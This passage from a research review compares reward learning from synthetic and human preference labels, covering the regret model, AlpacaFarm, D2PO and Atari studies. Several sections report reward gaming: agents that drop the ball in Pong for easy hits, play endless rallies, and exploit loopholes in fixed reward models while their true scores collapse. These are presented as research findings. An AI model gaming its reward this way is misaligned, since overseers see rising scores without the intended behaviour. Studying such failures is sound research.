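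Under the usual model, which they call partial return, the chance of preferring segment 1 is $\sigma(G_1 - G_2)$, where $G$ is the total reward within a segment. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behavior from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(G + V(\text{end})\big)$$

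where $V$ is the most reward that one can still collect from a given position. The chance of preferring segment 1 is then $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and two travelers start five steps from their goal, so $V(\text{start}) = -5$. One takes two steps toward the goal and the other takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first traveler ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

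#### What each model recovers

Knox and colleagues first asked what a learner could recover from unlimited choices of each kind. Their standard was a learned reward with the same best policies as the true one. They proved that choices based on regret always meet this standard, with or without noise. Choices based on total reward can fail for several reasons:

- Choices without noise reveal nothing about margins. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning $w$ and losing 10. The risk is worth taking only if $w$ is above 10. But a noiseless judge ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether $w$ is 9 or 11.
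- In tasks that can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the goal. With −1 per step, the best policy finishes quickly, and with +1 it may never finish. The preference between two segments of equal length is the same in both cases.
- One-step segments don't show how much the judge discounts later rewards.

The first failure resembles the loss of margins with D2PO's fixed labels. Losing the margins matters less there, because a policy that writes an answer gets that answer's score for certain, so a correct ranking is enough to identify the best answer. The optimum under a KL penalty still depends on the margins, so a ranking alone can't recover it.

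They then simulated 100 randomly generated delivery tasks on a grid. Each model produced its own choices and learned a reward from them. The table adds up counts from the paper to show how many tasks had a learned reward that led to a near-optimal policy.

| Choices available | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

The learner learned more from regret-based choices at every size. This makes it desirable for people to choose by regret, but it isn't evidence that they do.

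#### Which model fits people

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a task in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays for fuel on every move. The researchers therefore knew the reward, even though people supplied the preferences. They excluded 93 participants who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The other 50 gave 1,812 preferences between three-move segments.

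The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.573, compared with 0.620 for total reward and 0.693 for guessing. A more flexible model, which fitted separate weights to the reward and to the start and end positions, had a loss of 0.548. Its weights show that people cared about the end position almost as much as about the reward along the way, and about half as much about the starting position.

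None of the models predicts individual choices well. A loss of 0.573 means the model typically assigned a probability of about 56% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for total reward. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so these figures don't describe ordinary pairs.

When used to learn a reward from the human choices, both models always led to near-optimal policies with about 180 choices or more. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model succeeded more often. The total-reward model reached these results only with a second round of data, which Knox and colleagues collected specifically to improve it after it did worse than random behavior on the first round.

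Given these results, experiments with simulated robot teachers that simply add up rewards may give a misleading estimate of how many human labels a method needs, or of whether the learned reward will produce good behavior. This problem doesn't affect most rule-scored text tasks. Two finished answers to the same prompt have the same starting position and no reward left to collect, so the two models make identical predictions. Their predictions can differ for unfinished answers, single turns in a long conversation, or steps in an agent's work. The Word Collector samples are a borderline case because the 50-token limit cuts many of them off mid-sentence, and a human reader might well judge them by where they seemed to be heading.

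The regret model also rests on questionable assumptions. It requires people to recognize good behavior, which is harder in a field they don't know. Knox and colleagues also expect that training and the labelling interface's design can influence how people choose. They pooled all participants' choices as if one person had made them, an assumption they call convenient but flawed.

### Votes and stated preferences

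Even with a good model of how people choose, researchers still have to decide which human response they want to predict. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They had language models write an answer for each level, and another language model scored all the answers on logic, emotional appeal and expression.

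When asked for more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and explicit reasoning. In the real answers, explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes, while emotional appeal and expression had stronger positive ones. A predictor trained on the AI answers ranked other AI answers with a correlation of 0.95 with their intended level of engagement, but its correlation on real answers was −0.07. Four language models that judged the real answers directly also did poorly, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

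The study's human evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the language models were simply wrong about what people like. Annotators who compared AI answers with real ones preferred the AI answer in 60% of cases (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%), even though they thought the real answer was more likely to be human-written in 93%. Answering both questions on the same screen may have influenced their choices. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of preference, because votes also depend on how many people see an answer and when.

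These findings are more of a problem for trained judges than for word counts, since nobody expects a noun count to predict votes. A language model judge looks like a stand-in for readers, and its agreement with other AI-generated data can make it seem more reliable than it is. Similarly, when the same rule labeled both the training and the test pairs, a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs shows only that it learned the rule. That may be enough to compare training methods, but a claim that the winning method would also please people needs separate evidence. In this study, the result could depend on whether "people" meant the voters or the annotators.

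## Experiments that compared synthetic and human labels

Running the same training method on both synthetic and human labels is the most direct way to test whether a result from synthetic labels also holds for people. The main experiments that did this date from 2017 to 2023. They used simulated robots, Atari games and a 7-billion-parameter language model, so their results come from systems much weaker than current ones.

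Rankings, mechanisms and numbers could all carry over from synthetic to human labels. A ranking carries over if the same method does best with both. A mechanism carries over if the same cause has the same effect with both, as when errors in a reward model lead to overoptimization. A number, such as how many labels a method needs, carries over if it is the same for both. Any of these can carry over without the others. For example, the same method might do best with both kinds of label but need more of one kind than the other.

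### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. Either a person or a program compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behavior and chose one clip from each pair. The program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. These choices were used to train a reward model, which supplied the agent's reward during training.

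In its robotics tasks, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. If an agent learns as much from 700 human labels as from 350 synthetic ones, the human labels are half as efficient. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, except for Ant, a four-legged robot that learned clearly more from human labels. Annotators had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

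The Atari agents learned from 5,500 human labels. In most games they did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were sometimes less effective because annotators made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than both synthetic labels and the game's score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, but the annotators rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

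These efficiency figures are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average five runs for robots and three for Atari. One of the researchers labeled two of the robotics tasks because there was too little time to use contractors. The study scored every agent by the true reward, so it measured how well agents learned a programmed reward from human labels, not whether people liked the resulting behavior.

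### Why human labels did worse in three games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with up to 6,800 labels. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. Human and synthetic labels gave similar results in most games. Human labels did better only in Beamrider and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

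A low score could have four causes: the reward model fits the labels badly, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, annotators make mistakes, or annotators want something other than a high game score. Only the first two can affect a run with synthetic labels. To separate the causes, Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the game scores and trained agents on synthetic labels with errors added at a chosen rate.

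In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the reward model learned this preference. Sometimes the learned reward made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalized deaths, although the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

The annotators mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs of clips. Synthetic errors at these rates did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. That game rarely awards points, so most pairs are ties and the few informative labels presumably matter more.

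Random label flips would not have reproduced the behavior in Pong, because they don't favor hits over points. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not have fixed it either, if they continued to value hits. A synthetic annotator built from the game score leaves out people's ideas about good play. These ideas helped in Ant and Enduro, but Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators who favored clips of promising exploration created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior.

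The number of labels needed also differed between synthetic and human labels. Agents solved Pong with very few synthetic labels, but with human labels their results improved significantly when the budget rose from 3,400 to 6,800 labels. As in the earlier study, each result with human labels comes from one run.

### AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods

Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaFarm to predict which training methods would work best with human labels, and they tested whether it did. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on 10,000 examples of good answers, then used the resulting model to write two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. Simulated annotators labeled these pairs for one set of training runs, and crowdworkers labeled them for another.

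To evaluate a trained model, the researchers compared its answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels.

Of the 13 simulated annotators, five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. Their prompts differ in format and number of examples, and two ask for a preference for long or for short answers. The agreement rates mentioned earlier (65% for these annotators and 66% for another crowdworker) may slightly favor the simulation, because the researchers dropped a crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. But this person was a clear outlier, and dropping one crowdworker out of 16 can't have changed the result much.

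The researchers left the random flips out of evaluation, where they would move all win rates closer to 50% without changing their expected order. The table shows win rates against Davinci003 in percent, with the gain over the starting model in brackets. The standard errors are just under two points.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 (+10.1) | 55.1 (+10.8) |
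| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0 (+8.3) | 50.7 (+6.4) |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 (+5.2) | 45.7 (+1.4) |
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 (−0.1) | 37.9 (−6.4) |

Expert iteration trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples, as scored by a reward model. Binary FeedME trains it to imitate the preferred answer in each pair.

Across all the models compared, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the two orders are identical. This figure includes models that the researchers didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which are so far apart in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Among the six other models, the correlation is 0.94, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the starting model and a version fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

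Neither of those two models learned from preference labels, so the evidence that a ranking of preference-based methods carries over from synthetic to human labels comes from the other four, which ranked in the same order both times. A random order would match one time in 24. This is encouraging but weak evidence, especially since PPO's lead over best-of-1,024 in the simulation is only about one standard error.

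The sizes of the gains were less reliable. PPO gained about as much with human labels as in the simulation, but expert iteration lost most of its gain. Binary FeedME had made no difference in the simulation, but with human labels it made the model clearly worse.

Crowdworkers and simulated annotators may also agree partly because both favor longer answers. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs and simulated annotators in 64%. PPO lengthened the average answer from 278 characters to 637 (the paper gives the second figure in tokens, but answers had a limit of 300 tokens). The same bias could explain why crowdworkers ranked the 7-billion-parameter PPO model above ChatGPT, whose prompt asked for answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, and with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003 and the PPO model won 44%.

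In AlpacaFarm, DPO and PPO tied at 46.8% in the simulation, but the researchers didn't evaluate DPO with human labels, so how the two methods compare remains uncertain. The researchers suggest that a separate reward model may be important, because two methods without one failed to improve on the starting model. However, DPO also lacks a separate reward model, and it matched PPO in the simulation.

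### Methods that had worked on simpler tasks

Dubois and colleagues remark that methods validated on simpler tasks performed poorly in AlpacaFarm. One example is Quark, which sorts a policy's samples by reward. The version they used trains on the best group. Earlier work had found Quark effective for controlling the properties of generated text. In AlpacaFarm, the reward of its samples rose during training, but its win rate of 35.6% was no better than the starting model's. Binary reward conditioning, which marks each training answer as good or bad and then asks the model for a good one, reached only 32.4%.

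Success at controlling one property of a text didn't predict success at following instructions, so rankings of methods on simple tasks such as Word Collector may not hold for instruction following. However, the researchers had modified Quark to save computation, for example by discarding old samples, and the original might have done better. They also left both methods out of the human evaluation because of poor results during development, so only simulated annotators judged them.

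### Why a consistent judge hid overoptimization

Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler simulation, with a single GPT-4 prompt labeling all the pairs. Its labels matched human labels about as often as those from the group of 13 did, but they almost never changed when the same pair was labeled again. This simulation led to a wrong conclusion about the methods.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies scored higher on the reward model, both with human labels and with AlpacaFarm's noisy labels. With the GPT-4 labels, win rates never fell, so best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, even though PPO had done better with human labels. A judge can agree with people on individual comparisons and still rank the methods incorrectly.

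The likely explanation is that consistent labels are easy to learn. A reward model trained on them makes few errors for the policy to exploit. Human labels are less consistent, which makes the reward model worse. To measure consistency, the researchers compared single labels with the majority of three others of the same kind. The disagreement rate was 35% for people and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. For the 13 simulated annotators, it was 26% without randomly flipped labels and 43% with them.

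They then used best-of-$n$ sampling to test the effects of random flips and multiple prompts separately. Without flips, win rates kept rising with more samples, whether the labels came from one prompt or all 13. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt caused some overoptimization, and the effect was strongest with both flips and all 13 prompts, so the flips were the main cause. By the arithmetic for close pairs, flipping 25% of the labels makes 10,000 pairs about as informative as 2,500 unflipped ones.

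The resemblance to human data is partly by design. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused overoptimization. The simulation therefore shows that label noise can cause overoptimization, but it isn't evidence that people make random errors at this rate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't the only possible cause. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, while AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion, and the larger size may have made consistent labels easier to learn. A written rule without noise could either produce overoptimization or hide it, depending on how accurately the reward model learns the rule.

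Realistic noise also makes simulated labels a poor substitute for human ones in training. When crowdworkers judged a PPO policy trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy labels, it won 43% of its comparisons with Davinci003, no better than the starting model's 44%. In simulated evaluation, that policy had appeared to improve by ten points. Training on the consistent GPT-4 labels gave 50% with crowdworkers, and training on human labels gave 55%. AlpacaFarm's noisy labels are useful for choosing a method to run on human labels, but people may not prefer a policy trained on the noisy labels to the starting model.

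### D2PO's chat experiments

Singhal and colleagues tested whether D2PO's advantage on rule-scored tasks would hold in chat, using trained models as judges. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one experiment, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5 and the budget was 500 gold labels during training. In the other, the gold reward came from Eurus, which was then the best reward model on a public benchmark, and the budget was 3,000 labels. (A chart caption in the paper gives 500 for this experiment too.)

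With both trained judges, D2PO reached a higher gold reward than DPO trained on fresh answers with only gold labels, the same ranking as on Word Collector. The researchers describe these results as small-scale, initial evidence. Early in training with Eurus as the judge, updating the reward model made it more accurate than the original, but the improvement was smaller than on the rule-scored tasks.

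Singhal and colleagues also evaluated the models against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. All the scores were between 6% and 11%, with no consistent pattern. They attribute this to differences between their gold rewards and what AlpacaEval measures. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a higher gold reward meant better answers. The comparison was also uneven, because they chose the baseline's checkpoint by gold reward and the D2PO checkpoint by its reward model's score.

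No people labeled or evaluated answers in these experiments. The experiments test whether a ranking under a written rule also holds under a trained judge, which is an easier test than whether it holds with people.

### Which findings are likely to carry over

Numbers, including training settings, are the least likely to carry over from synthetic tasks. In AlpacaFarm, the KL coefficient that worked best for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. AlpacaFarm attributes such differences partly to the scale of the reward model's scores. In D2PO's baseline, four passes over each batch of gold labels worked best on Word Collector, but two worked better in chat. Settings tuned on a synthetic task could therefore make a good method look bad on human labels, so each method needs retuning.

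A ranking can stay the same under such changes if they affect all the methods about equally, but label noise doesn't always do so. In the experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, for example, a high enough flip rate reversed the order of iterative and offline DPO. A ranking found with noise-free labels is more believable if it also holds at several realistic error rates. This check still wouldn't reveal a difference in goals, such as the annotators' preference for hits over points in Pong.

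A mechanism found with synthetic labels is more likely to carry over to human labels if its cause is also present there. Overoptimization is the best-supported example, because AlpacaFarm observed it with human labels and human judges. There is less direct evidence that a reward model needs new labels as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models trained only on early clips led to strange behavior. In Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on fixed reward models from successful runs. In three games, the agents found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed.

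These failures resemble the loss of accuracy in Singhal and colleagues' fixed reward models. Similar results with robots, games and text suggest that the problem is general. But all these tests used synthetic labels, so they don't show how quickly the problem would develop with human labels.

Recent work has extended the comparison to larger models without adding human labels. Asghari and colleagues found that their online method did better than offline training, as did a compromise that retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 labels. They say using a judge much larger than the policy makes their results "more likely to carry over" to people, but they didn't test this with human labels. Tajwar and colleagues' check on AlpacaFarm prompts also used a trained judge.

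None of these studies validates word or noun counts against human labels. To do so, researchers would have to train the same methods on both a count and human preferences, then compare how the methods rank. The cost would be modest for D2PO, whose GPT-4 experiment used 500 labels in five rounds of 100, which human annotators could provide between stages of training. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, the total would be roughly $2,800 before computing costs: $900 for labels during three training runs each of D2PO and its gold-label baseline, $480 for a shared set of 1,600 initial labels, and about $1,450 for human evaluation of the six final models.
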